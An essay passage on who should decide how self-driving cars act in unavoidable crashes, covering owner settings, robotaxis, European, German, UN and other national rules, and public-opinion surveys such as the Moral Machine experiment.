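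Insurance could make selfish settings more expensive without taking away the choice. Contissa and colleagues expect higher premiums for these settings, and Sell (2023), in *Ethical decision-making in autonomous vehicles*, also mentions taxes. But the added premium would be tiny because these crashes are so rare. If a car drives 12,000 miles a year and meets such a case once in 84 billion miles, the rate guessed earlier, it will meet one about every seven million years. Paying $25 million for the five deaths would then add less than $4 a year to the premium, and hardly anyone would give up protection for their family to save that.

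### In a robotaxi

A robotaxi passenger doesn't own the car and may be in it for only ten minutes. The readers who thought a car's owner should decide would have to leave the choice to the operator. If the operator also developed the software, as Waymo did, leaving the choice to owners means leaving it to the manufacturer.

Millar's argument holds up better when passengers don't own the car, because it depends on whose life is in danger. Contissa and colleagues also give control of the "ethical knob" to the passenger rather than the owner. An app could ask everyone to choose a setting before their first ride, but most people would probably skip the question, and the company that chose the default would decide for them. Two strangers sharing a ride might also choose opposite settings, and the car couldn't follow both.

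The legal problem looks worse. The knob is supposed to move responsibility to the user, which makes some sense for an owner who chooses a setting, insures the car and lives with it for years. It makes much less sense for a tourist on a ten-minute trip, who could become liable for a death because of a setting in an app. The company has the data and the money, and it chose the route, so it shouldn't be able to transfer liability to passengers by letting them choose the setting.

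Robotaxis also drive empty between trips, like the car in the five-or-one case, so there is no passenger to choose. The customer waiting for the car has no better claim to decide than the six people in danger.

Bus passengers can't tell the driver whom to hit either, and few seem to feel wronged by this. They can reasonably expect the driver to follow public rules, and they can get off. Robotaxi passengers have a similar claim to know, before they get in, whether the car would sacrifice them, and to refuse the ride if they don't like the answer. This is much less than Millar wanted, but it respects the part of medical consent that concerns the patient's own risk. It is less useful to someone who has no other way home.

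### Choices an owner could keep

An owner could still have a knob that turns only from impartial towards altruistic. At a setting of 0.25, the car would give a pedestrian's life three times the weight of its passenger's, so it would accept up to three times as much risk to her as it spared the pedestrian. This would sometimes raise the expected number of deaths, since she might accept a 25 per cent chance of dying to spare the pedestrian a 10 per cent chance. But if she is a competent adult travelling alone, she is giving up her own safety, as people do when they run into burning houses to save others.

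Some people may want this. In a representative German survey, Krügel and Uhl showed people interactive pictures of traffic situations and asked how a self-driving car should drive. Participants were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users. The researchers suggest that the conflict between passengers and everyone else may be milder when the choice is about risks instead of certain deaths.

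Millar's example of the deer supports his argument better than his example of the child. If the road is otherwise empty, a lone passenger who wants her car to risk hitting the wall to avoid an animal endangers nobody else, and a designer who forbids it is overruling her decision about her own life. If a motorcyclist is close behind, her decision could endanger the rider too.

On an ordinary road, it is harder for an owner to protect others at her own risk alone. She might want her car to leave cyclists a wider gap, but in the earlier example, the widest gap led to more additional deaths in cars than it prevented among cyclists, and some of those deaths were in oncoming cars. She can't accept that risk for the people in them. She could instead set her car to wait behind every cyclist until the road is clear, which would delay her somewhat and the drivers behind her a little.

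## Leaving the choice to governments

A car's owner can't accept a risk on behalf of drivers in the oncoming lane, but a parliament does something similar whenever it sets a speed limit. It can also bind every manufacturer at once, which matters because no company gains much by going first. Kirchmair expects carmakers to avoid the subject unless the law forces them to address it, since any answer involves somebody's death and won't help sell cars, as Mercedes found in 2016.

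Pedestrians also have some influence over a government. They can vote, complain to their representatives or challenge a law in court, although children and foreign visitors use the same roads and can't vote. A government can also make every company run the same simulated crashes and publish the results.

These are reasons to let governments decide. Kirchmair goes further and argues that European governments have to, because of the right to life.

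### What the right to life requires

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, forbids states to kill except in narrow circumstances. It also obliges them to take reasonable precautions against deadly dangers that they know or ought to know about. States don't have to ban cars, but they do have to regulate traffic, for example by limiting how much drivers may drink. Kirchmair thinks the same duty obliges states to allow self-driving cars if the cars make roads much safer.

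He then applies the duty to the five-or-one case. If the state requires the car to swerve, it is responsible for the death of the one. If it forbids the swerve, it lets five people die who could have lived. Requiring a random choice would lead to more deaths in total than always sparing the larger group. If the state makes no rule, companies decide, and Kirchmair thinks they have no right to. So the state interferes with somebody's right to life whatever it does, and it has to justify its choice.

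The exceptions in Article 2 don't provide a justification. A state may use deadly force when absolutely necessary to defend someone against unlawful violence, make an arrest or put down a riot, and none of the six pedestrians is attacking anyone. Kirchmair looks for a justification in a hostage case. In 2002 Russian forces pumped gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hundreds of people, and more than 120 hostages died. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the decision to use gas because the hostages had a real chance of surviving, though it condemned how the authorities organised the rescue. When a car swerves, the person at the roadside usually has some chance of surviving too.

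Kirchmair concedes an important difference between the cases, since the Russian forces were also trying to save the hostages. The swerve does nothing for the person at the roadside, who was otherwise in no danger. He therefore adds a version of the ex ante argument, which treats all road users as one group facing similar dangers. As before, this argument works less well for people who usually walk alone.

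He thinks Article 2 neither requires nor forbids cars that save the greater number, and that the court may leave individual countries some room to decide. But in his view the duty to protect life "might well" favour the larger group, even when the people in the smaller group are almost certain to die.

Some of his supporting points are weaker. He notes that the law punishes genocide differently from murder, but genocide is a separate crime because the killers intend to destroy a group, not because they kill more people. He also notes that the law of war tolerates civilian deaths in proportion to an attack's military advantage, but that rule doesn't weigh deaths against other deaths, and few people would want to apply it to traffic.

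### A state that orders a death

Foot thought that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them, and the Convention follows a similar pattern. A state may kill only for a few listed purposes, but it need only take reasonable precautions to protect people. If ordering cars to swerve counts as killing, and failing to order it counts only as failing to protect, then Kirchmair's options aren't equally bad, and the state should not order cars to swerve into the person at the roadside.

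This objection is strongest against a state that would otherwise do nothing. If the state orders cars to stay in their lanes, the cars will hit the five because the law required their makers to program them that way. A government that writes any rule for the crash is therefore in roughly the position of Foot's tram driver, who injures somebody whichever way he steers. Only a government that writes no rule can call itself a bystander, which may partly explain why legislators have written so little. Even then the claim is a bit weak, because officials approve these cars for sale and could ask what the software does.

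In Germany the objection has more legal force because of the 2006 judgment on hijacked planes. Kirchmair reports that most German legal scholars read the constitution's guarantee of human dignity as a strict ban on offsetting one life against another. Austria's constitution has no such explicit guarantee, but the Austrian lawyer Iris Eisenberger still rejects programming cars to kill the fewest people. Others there disagree with her. The same rule could therefore be constitutional in Austria and unconstitutional in Germany.

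Another complaint, which worried the German Ethics Commission, is that the state would be imposing its morality on people. The complaint is fair if the law stops a lone passenger from giving up her own safety, but it doesn't apply when the car is empty. A rule about which strangers a car may endanger is no more paternalistic than a ban on drunk driving. Strict rules could also put buyers off and delay the safety gains. That is a reason for governments to choose the rules carefully, but it doesn't justify leaving the choice to somebody else.

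### What Germany put into law

Under section 1e(2) of Germany's Road Traffic Act, which parliament added in 2021, a self-driving car must have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of what is at stake and put human life first. If it can't avoid endangering human life, it must not weigh people differently based on their personal characteristics.

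The car must therefore hit a parked van rather than a person, and may not prefer a young person to an old one. Legislators took these requirements from the Ethics Commission, but Kirchmair points out that they left out its ban on offsetting victims against one another. They didn't require cars to protect the larger group either. Kriebitz and colleagues think it plausible that the act follows the commission's view on numbers anyway, given the constitutional court's rulings. A manufacturer would be taking a considerable risk if it assumed either that the act bans offsetting or that it doesn't.

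A decree of June 2022 added what lawyers call the "Mercedes rule", after von Hugo's remark about saving the person in the car. If a car can protect its occupants only by endangering other road users or uninvolved people, it may not put its occupants' safety ahead of theirs. The rule covers only conflicts between occupants and people outside the car, so it doesn't apply to an empty car.

Even this rule is hard to apply when the groups at risk differ in size. Suppose a car carrying five people must hit either a wall, killing all five, or a single pedestrian. A car that counts every life equally hits the pedestrian. His family could say that it sacrificed somebody outside to save the people inside. The manufacturer could answer that the car would have hit the wall if one person had been inside and five outside, so it didn't value the pedestrian less for being outside. The manufacturer probably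 has the better reading, but its defence depends on counting lives, which most German legal scholars think a car may not do.

### What the European Union left to the maker

In 2020 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published twenty recommendations on the ethics of automated vehicles, covering safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility, according to Reed et al. (2021). The group declined to say what a car should do in each dilemma. Kirchmair reports that one reason was that a car might struggle to switch from ordinary risk reduction to special rules at the last moment. The group wanted the public to help find answers. It also suggested that a car's behaviour in an unavoidable crash could be ethical if it followed from how the car distributed risk at all times, with the aim of safer roads and equality between categories of road users.

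This is good advice for passing a cyclist, because motorists and cyclists are different categories. It helps much less with a choice between five pedestrians and one, who all belong to the same category. The Munich planner also distributes risk all the time, and whether it swerves or stays in its lane depends on which set of weights it uses.

Two years later the European Union adopted Regulation 2022/1426, its rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Points 2.1.1 to 2.1.2 of Annex II cover emergencies. The car must brake or steer to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions and "minimise risks" to its occupants and other road users. It may not weigh people by personal characteristics or put its occupants' protection ahead of that of people outside. It should also consider how vulnerable different road users are.

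None of this settles what the empty car should do, because being one of five isn't a personal characteristic and the car has no occupants to favour. That leaves the duty to minimise risks, which Kirchmair says one could read either way. It could mean minimising everybody's combined risk, which made the car swerve in the first planner example, or minimising the risk to the person in the greatest danger, which kept the car in its lane. Two manufacturers could therefore cite the same duty and get approval from the same official for opposite behaviour.

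| What the maker programs the car to do | Under the EU's emergency rules |
|---|---|
| Swerve and hit one person instead of five | No explicit rule |
| Brake in its lane and hit the five | No explicit rule |
| Toss a coin | No explicit rule, but hard to defend as minimising risk |
| Give people who crossed on red less weight | Unclear |
| Put pedestrians before its own passengers | No explicit rule |
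| Put its own passengers before pedestrians | Forbidden |
| Spare the young before the old | Forbidden |

The duty to consider vulnerability can conflict with the ban on using personal characteristics. A carmaker can allow for the fact that pedestrians are easier to injure than people in cars without knowing anything about them. But an 80-year-old pedestrian is also easier to injure than a 30-year-old, and a car that gave her more protection for that reason would be taking her age into account.

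A car can also treat people differently without an explicit formula for doing so. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, points out that sensors have more trouble detecting small objects, including children, and that a network may be worse at recognising groups who rarely appear in its training data. If the five are schoolchildren standing close together, the car might count three. A maker could obey the ban on weighting people by age and still sell a car that protects children less. Hölzer wants policymakers to decide how much of this disparity to accept, since better engineering can reduce it but not remove it.

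Officials who approve the cars have had little help with these rules. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (edited by Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), a guide for officials and manufacturers from the Commission's research centre, includes no guidance on the paragraph about emergencies. It does discuss how safe a car has to be overall. Manufacturers define their own criteria for this, and the regulation gives one death in 10 million hours of driving as an example of what might be acceptable.

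A target like that has almost no effect on the choice between five and one. At the rate guessed earlier, once in 84 billion miles, cars averaging 30 miles an hour would face that choice about once every 2.8 billion hours. Hitting the five instead of the one would add four deaths each time, or about 0.014 deaths per 10 million hours. That is 1.4 per cent of the number the target allows, so either choice would meet it.

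The regulation does let investigators find out more afterwards. A car must record when it begins an emergency manoeuvre, when it collides with something, and when it deliberately crossed a lane line shortly beforehand. The required data include a reason for each event "as appropriate", but not how many people the software detected or which other paths it rejected. An investigator could therefore know that the car swerved without knowing whether it did so to save five people.

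The latest revision, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), left the rules on emergencies unchanged. It altered some definitions and added requirements for cars that park themselves. The Commission wanted to let manufacturers sell those cars in unlimited numbers, whereas other fully automated models remain limited to 1,500 registrations a year under the small-series scheme.

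### A rule that does give an answer

Hölzer points to a rule that comes much closer to settling the matter, UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that drive themselves in some conditions but can ask a human to take over. Such a car may swerve only if swerving is at least as safe for everybody as braking, doesn't cause a collision with another road user in the car's predicted path, and doesn't force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard. If the only way to miss five people, or even fifty, is to hit one, the car has to brake and hit the larger group.

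Fully driverless cars fall outside this regulation. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz and wrote the article as a doctoral candidate in Hamburg, thinks the distinction hardly matters in an emergency, because there is no point in asking a human to take over moments before a crash. He is right that asking would be pointless, but the distinction means a robotaxi may be free to make a swerve that the law forbids for a car with somebody in the driver's seat, which is hard to justify.

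Hölzer also thinks the German statute leads to a similar result. A maker can't claim that a swerve reduces harm unless it can predict the consequences well enough, and other people may react unpredictably once the car leaves its lane. He concludes that cars should brake by default until they can manage this uncertainty. Like the danger of mistaken swerves, his argument supports braking for now. It doesn't show that the statute would still require a car to hit the five if its predictions were good. It also doesn't settle what the skidding car should do, since that car will cause a collision either way.

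### The rest of the world in late 2026

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules take the form of a global technical regulation and UN Regulation No. 185 (GlobalAutoRegs). They take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026).

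Manufacturers must have audited safety procedures, test their systems credibly, monitor cars on the road and provide evidence that they pose "no unreasonable risk". In Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), François Guichard, the secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles, described the rules as a common framework to replace fragmented national approaches. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the regulation relies on a structured argument for each vehicle's safety instead of a single measure of performance.

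Under these requirements, a company argues that its cars are safe enough, and national authorities judge the argument. A company could make a respectable case for swerving or for staying in lane. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in September 2026 officials were still reviewing a document on how to interpret the rules. They could discuss numbers more easily in that document than in the regulation itself.

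Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must write a statement of safety principles and put it before Parliament. The principles must aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer overall. The act has no rule about whether to save five people over one. Comparing cars with careful drivers doesn't supply one either, because a careful driver might brake or swerve, and courts make allowances for anyone who had half a second to react. But a minister could address the question in the statement without a new act.

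China helped lead the work on the UN rules and has been preparing a mandatory national standard. By June 2026 its industry ministry had finished the draft and was seeking approval, according to Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026) ("World's first global technical regulation on automated driving, led by China, approved"). The draft is more detailed than the UN rules and includes standardised test scenarios. If officials added a five-or-one case to them, they would have to decide which result counts as a pass. China's science ministry has also issued ethics guidance for developers, but it doesn't bind companies the way a mandatory standard does.

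Kirchmair found in 2023 that neither federal nor state law in the United States regulated moral dilemmas. Arizona, for example, required a driverless car to reach a "minimal risk condition" if its driving system failed, usually by coming to a stop. That requirement doesn't cover a case where the system is working and five people step out too close for the car to stop. Xinhua lists the United States among the countries that endorsed the UN rules, but a country that votes for a global technical regulation only has to consider adopting it. Without a statute, a jury would judge the manufacturer's choice after a fatal crash.

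Italy's government approved a draft reform of its Highway Code on 13 October 2026. The draft defines automated and fully automated vehicles and creates a *controllore*, a person who must intervene in emergencies and is responsible for the vehicle even while it drives itself. In the Giornale di Brescia's *Se il volante passa all’intelligenza artificiale chi decide cosa è giusto?* ("If artificial intelligence takes the wheel, who decides what is right?"), the journalist Marco Tedoldi objects that making someone responsible for a crash doesn't establish who may choose the car's principles beforehand. The *controllore* could hardly intervene in the second before the car hits the five people, so the reform might hold the *controllore* responsible for a decision that somebody else programmed.

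### Writing a rule that software can follow

Kirchmair thinks general duties such as reducing harm leave manufacturers too much freedom, and that "we have to put numbers in the law". A government could, for instance, let a car turn towards an uninvolved person only if the total risk on its present path is at least *k* times the risk on the new one. If *k* is 1, the car follows the greater-number rule. A higher *k* protects uninvolved people more, as the weight described earlier does. Legislators could debate *k* without knowing engineering, because it is roughly the number of people who must be in danger before a car may turn towards one who isn't.

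They would also need to decide how sure the software must be that the people are real, how to compare deaths with injuries, and whether to count everybody inside another vehicle. Kirchmair expects that cars could soon count the people in two groups, but not predict who would suffer life-threatening injuries. Hölzer doubts cars can always count the people. A law that set *k* at 1 could increase deaths if cars swerved by mistake too often. Parliament could reduce this risk by choosing *k* and letting a safety agency decide when the software is good enough to apply it.

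The agency could also regulate results instead of formulas. It could run each model through thousands of simulated crashes and refuse approval if the car turned towards the lone pedestrian when the law prohibited it. This would work even for a trained network. Companies would have an incentive to train their cars for the test, so the agency would have to keep some of the crashes secret and change them regularly.

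Which part of government decides matters too. The European Commission adopted the ban on ranking people outside the car below its occupants as an implementing regulation, a type of law it makes after consulting a committee of national officials, without a vote in the European Parliament. One of the main arguments for leaving the five-or-one choice to governments is that the people at risk would have some say, and they have very little say over a technical committee, even if few people would object to one setting the top speed of a car that parks itself.

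Governments can also use speed limits to prevent the choice from arising. By the earlier formulas, the distances needed to stop and to swerve are equal when *v* = 2√(2*wa*). For a swerve of two metres on dry asphalt, that is about 40 km/h. Below that speed, a car that has room to swerve also has room to stop, so it never has to choose whom to hit. On a wet road with half the grip, the figure is about 28 km/h. A limit of 30 km/h on streets full of pedestrians would remove nearly all such choices there, though it would lengthen journeys somewhat for everyone who drives. It would not help on faster country roads, where a car can often still swerve when it can no longer stop.

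## What the public wants and whether that should settle it

A parliament could ask the public how to set *k*, the number of people who must be in danger before a car may turn towards one person who is safe. Researchers have asked similar questions since 2015, mostly about crashes in which somebody is certain to die. Most people want the car to save the larger group, but they are much less keen to own a car that might sacrifice them.

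### Six surveys about sacrifice

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; final version in Science, 2016) reported six online surveys of Americans. The surveys had 1,928 participants in total, according to *Driving on autopilot*, Science in the Classroom's annotated edition of the paper. Participants earned 25 cents each through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and weren't necessarily representative of the country.

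In the first survey, 76 per cent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians, and 67 per cent expected manufacturers to program cars that way. The second survey, with 451 participants, varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23 per cent approved of the sacrifice when it would save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved and was strong from about five pedestrians upward.

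The third survey asked 259 people to imagine riding with somebody else. Even when the other passenger was a relative, respondents rated the morality of the sacrifice at about 60 out of 100. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians.

They didn't want the law to require the sacrifice either. In the fifth survey, 376 participants rated their support for such a law, and the average was below 50 out of 100 in every version, even when software could save ten people. In the sixth, 393 participants rated how likely they were to buy a self-driving car. The median was 59 if the government didn't require the sacrifice and 21 if it did. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, and it is much like the one facing the Webers and the Rossis.

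The fourth survey is the most relevant to the five-or-one case, because it also covered swerving into a pedestrian. Its 267 participants divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car, once for how moral each was, once for how comfortable they were with it in other people's cars, and once for how likely they were to buy it. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for other people's cars, but only 33 for buying. A car that would swerve into one pedestrian scored well on all three measures if this saved ten people, but badly on all three if it saved just one other.

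The gap between approving of a car and wanting to buy it therefore seems to disappear when the person who dies is a stranger outside. That isn't very surprising, since the buyer of such a car risks nothing. So people's reluctance to buy cars that would sacrifice their passengers is no reason to expect resistance to a rule for empty cars.

### Whether a law would cost lives

Bonnefon and colleagues warned that requiring cars to sacrifice their passengers could lead to more deaths than it prevented, by delaying a technology that might eliminate up to 90 per cent of accidents. A rough calculation supports them. If the technology prevented 90 per cent of America's 39,254 road deaths in 2024, it would save about 35,300 people a year, or 97 a day. At the rate guessed earlier, the country would have about 39 crashes a year in which a car's software could determine who died. Even if every one of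 them involved a choice between one passenger and five pedestrians, the law would save only 156 lives a year, fewer than would be lost by delaying the full benefit of self-driving cars by two days.

It's less clear that the law would cause any delay. The participants had just read about a crash in which their own car killed them, and nobody could yet buy such a car. The fall in the median rating from 59 to 21 doesn't mean sales would fall by two thirds. Bonnefon and colleagues cautioned that the public debate was just beginning and that these attitudes might not last.

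Later surveys found a similar preference for cars that protect their passengers. Mayer (2022), in *Autonome Fahrzeuge und moralische Dilemmas* ("Autonomous Vehicles and Moral Dilemmas"), reports that Liu and Liu (2021) found people more willing to use a self-driving car that protects its passengers than one that minimises deaths, and perhaps willing to pay extra for it. These results make the preference more credible, but they still show only what people say they would choose.

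By 2026 people were riding in Waymo's robotaxis without any published rule on whether the car would sacrifice them to save five pedestrians. So at least some customers will ride without a promise of protection. They might behave differently if the company announced that it would sacrifice them, but no company has made such an announcement.

Public trust may also depend on things other than whom a car would save in a crash. The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that people hold machines to a standard they don't apply to human drivers, and that this slows adoption. Slotkin cites Waymo's own figures, in which the rate of crashes causing serious injury or worse is 94 per cent lower than for human drivers on the same roads. Yet when a power cut darkened traffic lights across a third of San Francisco in December 2025, videos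 of stalled Waymo cars spread online and a city supervisor called for a hearing, although the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions without a crash. If people lose confidence over cars that stop too readily, a rule for extremely rare crashes may have little effect on adoption.

Europe already bans self-driving cars that favour their occupants, but it also caps registrations of most models, so sales there say little about demand.

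### Forty million decisions

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) asked about self-driving cars on a much larger scale. Its website showed visitors a car whose brakes had failed and two possible outcomes, one if it stayed on course and one if it swerved. Visitors chose the outcome they preferred in 13 scenarios per session. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number and ages of the people in danger, whether they were in the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. About 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made nearly 40 million decisions.

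For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated the difference between the probability that visitors spared one kind of character and the probability that they spared the opposite kind. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists the results. Since every answer spared one side or the other, a difference of 0.51 means visitors spared the larger group about 76 per cent of the time. The table converts some of the others in the same way.

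| What visitors favoured | Difference | Approximate share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| People over pets | 0.58 | 79 per cent |
| The larger group over the smaller | 0.51 | 76 per cent |
| The young over the old | 0.49 | 75 per cent |
| Pedestrians crossing legally over jaywalkers | 0.35 | 68 per cent |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55 per cent |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53 per cent |

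Visitors cared a great deal about how many people were saved and very little about whether the car had to swerve. But the car's brakes had failed, and in that case even Thomson's final view favours swerving. The pedestrians were also on crossings, not on a pavement. The results are therefore less of a challenge to anyone who thinks a faultless car may not avoid five people who have just stepped out by swerving into somebody who was safe.

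The preference for sparing the larger group was stronger in some countries than in others. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three broad clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. People in individualistic cultures, which stress the distinctive value of each person, preferred sparing the larger group more strongly than people in collectivist ones. Age, sex, education, income, politics and religion made little difference among the roughly 490,000 visitors who answered questions about themselves.

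The forty million decisions don't come from a representative sample, because the visitors chose to take part. Some countries had barely 100 respondents, while one had nearly 450,000. Hölzer points out that no African cluster emerged because too few people there participated, and asks whether makers would need a different version of the car for each culture. They might not need one for choices about how many people to save, since the reported difference was in how strongly people favoured the larger group. But *k* represents the strength of that preference, so parliaments in different countries could still reasonably set different values for it.

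### What "equally" means

The Moral Machine made visitors choose between two groups, so nobody could say that a factor shouldn't count. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) gave some of the 2,352 British and American participants in their first study only those two choices and gave the others a third, to treat both groups' lives equally. Of the participants who had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved women, but 97.9 per cent of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

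The preference for larger groups was more resilient, as these figures from Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair show.

| Bigman and Gray's question about numbers | Save more people | Treat both equally |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, two options | 99.6 per cent | Not offered |
| Study 1, three options | 60.0 per cent | 39.7 per cent |
| Study 2, three options, reworded | 81.6 per cent | 17.9 per cent |

In their second study, Bigman and Gray reworded the third option, equal treatment, because it had been the only one that didn't mention killing. Some people may have assumed it meant nobody would die. The new wording said the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering their features, and far fewer people chose it.

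Hölzer thinks the last row of the table is the wrong way round, and reads the supplementary data as showing that 81.6 per cent of participants wanted equal treatment and only 17.9 per cent wanted to save more people. The correction would matter because Paulo and Kirchmair rely on the figure in a 2025 book about regulating these dilemmas. But it fits poorly with everything else published about the study. Bigman and Gray wrote that the only substantial change from the first study concerned people who break the law, and a rise in support for equality from 39.7 to 81.6 per cent would have been a much bigger change. In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues say that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, and a fall from 39.7 to 17.9 per cent is within that range. The original reading is therefore very probably correct.

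Some of the 39.7 per cent who chose equality may still have agreed with the 60 per cent about what the car should do. A car can treat people equally with respect to sex by ignoring it, but when five people are on one side and one is on the other, there are at least two ways to treat all six equally. The car could count each person once and save the five, as Parfit would, or toss a coin, as Taurek would.

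Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, tried to clear up this ambiguity by replacing "equally" with specific rules. They asked 102 people about crashes in which a car could save only one of two people, such as a doctor or a homeless person. Participants could choose whom to save or accept a rule that ignored who the two people were. They accepted the rule 76 per cent of the time when it was to stay on course, compared with 67 per cent for a random choice and 61 per cent for alternating between victims. Every crash set one person against another, so the study doesn't show that people want cars to stay on course when five people are in the way.

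Awad and colleagues also let visitors adjust nine sliders after their 13 decisions to show how much each factor should matter, with the midpoint meaning that it shouldn't matter. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the preference for saving more people stayed strong, but the preference for saving people of high social status largely vanished. Each slider's starting position was based on the visitor's earlier answers, and Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suspect that people didn't like to contradict themselves. That could partly explain why the preference for saving more people persisted, but it evidently didn't stop people from changing their minds about status.

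### At the wheel and in the road

People may not act the way they say they would in a questionnaire. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) had 189 people drive a virtual car and choose between two lanes. When one lane held one adult and the other held two, four or six, no more than 12 of the 189 drivers hit the larger group.

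The researchers then moved the single adult onto a pavement. They expected drivers to be reluctant to drive there, but most did, even to save only two people. In the model that best fitted the results, the threshold at which drivers swerved onto the pavement was between two and three people in the road. A parliament that copied these drivers would probably set *k* at two or three, so its cars would swerve in the five-or-one case.

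In another version, drivers could avoid a group only by going over a cliff. The best-fitting estimate of the point at which they switched to sacrificing themselves was between four and five people. But participants were in no real danger, and some said afterwards that the car had seemed too slow to kill the pedestrians. They had driven into the group to stop the car, expecting to cause injuries rather than deaths. This makes it hard to judge how willing participants would be to die for others, though it is less of a problem for the choice between two groups of pedestrians.

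At the University of Düsseldorf, Mayer tested how much people's answers depend on whose perspective they take. Participants saw pictures of a self-driving car heading for one or more pedestrians on a single-lane road with an obstacle. Mayer randomly assigned them to imagine being the passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. In the first two experiments, one passenger faced one, two, five or ten pedestrians. All three groups were more willing to sacrifice the passenger when there were more pedestrians. But those who imagined being the passenger were always the least willing, even with ten pedestrians, and those who imagined being a pedestrian were the most willing.

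Two further experiments reversed the numbers, with up to ten passengers and one pedestrian. The more passengers there were, the less willing people were to sacrifice them, even when they imagined being the pedestrian. So people lean towards saving themselves, and having more lives at stake on the other side reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Mayer also found no sign that participants said they would die for larger groups just to look good.

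Across different methods, public opinion is much more consistent about saving five people instead of one than about whether a passenger should die for one pedestrian. Most of Mayer's participants would have protected a single pedestrian over a single passenger, whereas only 23 per cent approved of that sacrifice in Bonnefon's second survey. A politician could therefore claim public support for either position by choosing which study to cite.

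None of Mayer's participants imagined being the person at the roadside, though. That person has the most to lose from the greater-number rule, and the results for passengers suggest that people who imagined being there would support it less. Mayer's last two experiments give another reason for caution about programming a car to swerve. People judged the same action in a crash to be less justifiable when a self-driving car did it than when a human driver did, even though the consequences were identical.

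### From answers to a rule

The most direct way to use public opinion is to build it into the car. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu et al., 2018) describes an experimental system that does this with data from the Moral Machine. The system estimates from each visitor's answers how much weight that person gives to features of a crash, such as the number of people who die. It averages these weights across visitors and picks the outcome with the highest total score, so it can choose an outcome even in crashes that no visitor saw.

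Averaging voters' weights can give a different result from counting their votes. Suppose every voter gives 1 point to each life saved. If the car swerves into somebody who was safe, 60 per cent of voters deduct 2 points and the other 40 per cent deduct 10. Saving five people at the cost of one life gains 4 points, so 60 per cent of voters want the car to swerve. But the average deduction is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2 points, so a car that uses the average stays in its lane. One can argue that strong convictions should count for more, but anyone who was told that the car follows the majority would be surprised. As with the system that learned from two raters, somebody has to decide how to combine conflicting answers before the public's preferences can determine what the car does.

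A learned vote also includes preferences it would be wrong to act on. Visitors to the Moral Machine favoured people of high status, and the transport researcher Noah Goodall said in Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* that they suggested "some unethical actions such as prioritizing dogs over criminals". Engineers could remove status and species from the system, but then their own moral judgement, or a legislature's, would override the vote.

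The philosopher John Harris rejects using public preferences to settle the question. According to Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, he compares the Moral Machine to finding out whether the world is flat by asking what people would prefer. Harris also cites an English case from 1884, in which two shipwrecked sailors killed and ate their cabin boy to save themselves and a third man. The court convicted the two sailors of murder, and the killing would still have been murder if the three men had outvoted the boy beforehand.

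That is a good argument against letting a majority authorise any killing that benefits it, but it doesn't show that the swerve is that kind of killing. Foot's tram driver also kills one person so that several others live, and few people call that murder. Philosophers who have thought about these cases for decades still disagree about the car, and Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair cite evidence that the order and wording of questions influence philosophers' moral judgements too. When experts can't agree on whether something is wrong, someone still has to choose a rule, and it isn't obvious that a small group of experts has a better claim to choose it than the people who will be crossing the road.

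Awad and colleagues gave public preferences a smaller role than Harris supposes. They wrote that these preferences shouldn't necessarily be the main guide to policy, but that policymakers should know what they are, because people won't buy or tolerate cars that follow ethical rules they find unacceptable. The neuroscientist Jana Schaich Borg similarly told Inside Science that society has to trust self-driving cars before they can save many lives. This is a reason to find out what would outrage people, but doing so doesn't establish what is right.

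Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair accept that majorities are suspect when they vote against an identifiable minority. Their example is a population that is 70 per cent elderly and votes for cars to spare the elderly. The lone walkers in the earlier example, a tenth of the population, are in a similar position. If everyone voted only to reduce their own risk, 90 per cent would vote for the swerve, but that majority wouldn't give a lone walker any reason to think the rule was fair.

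### Filtering opinion through ethics

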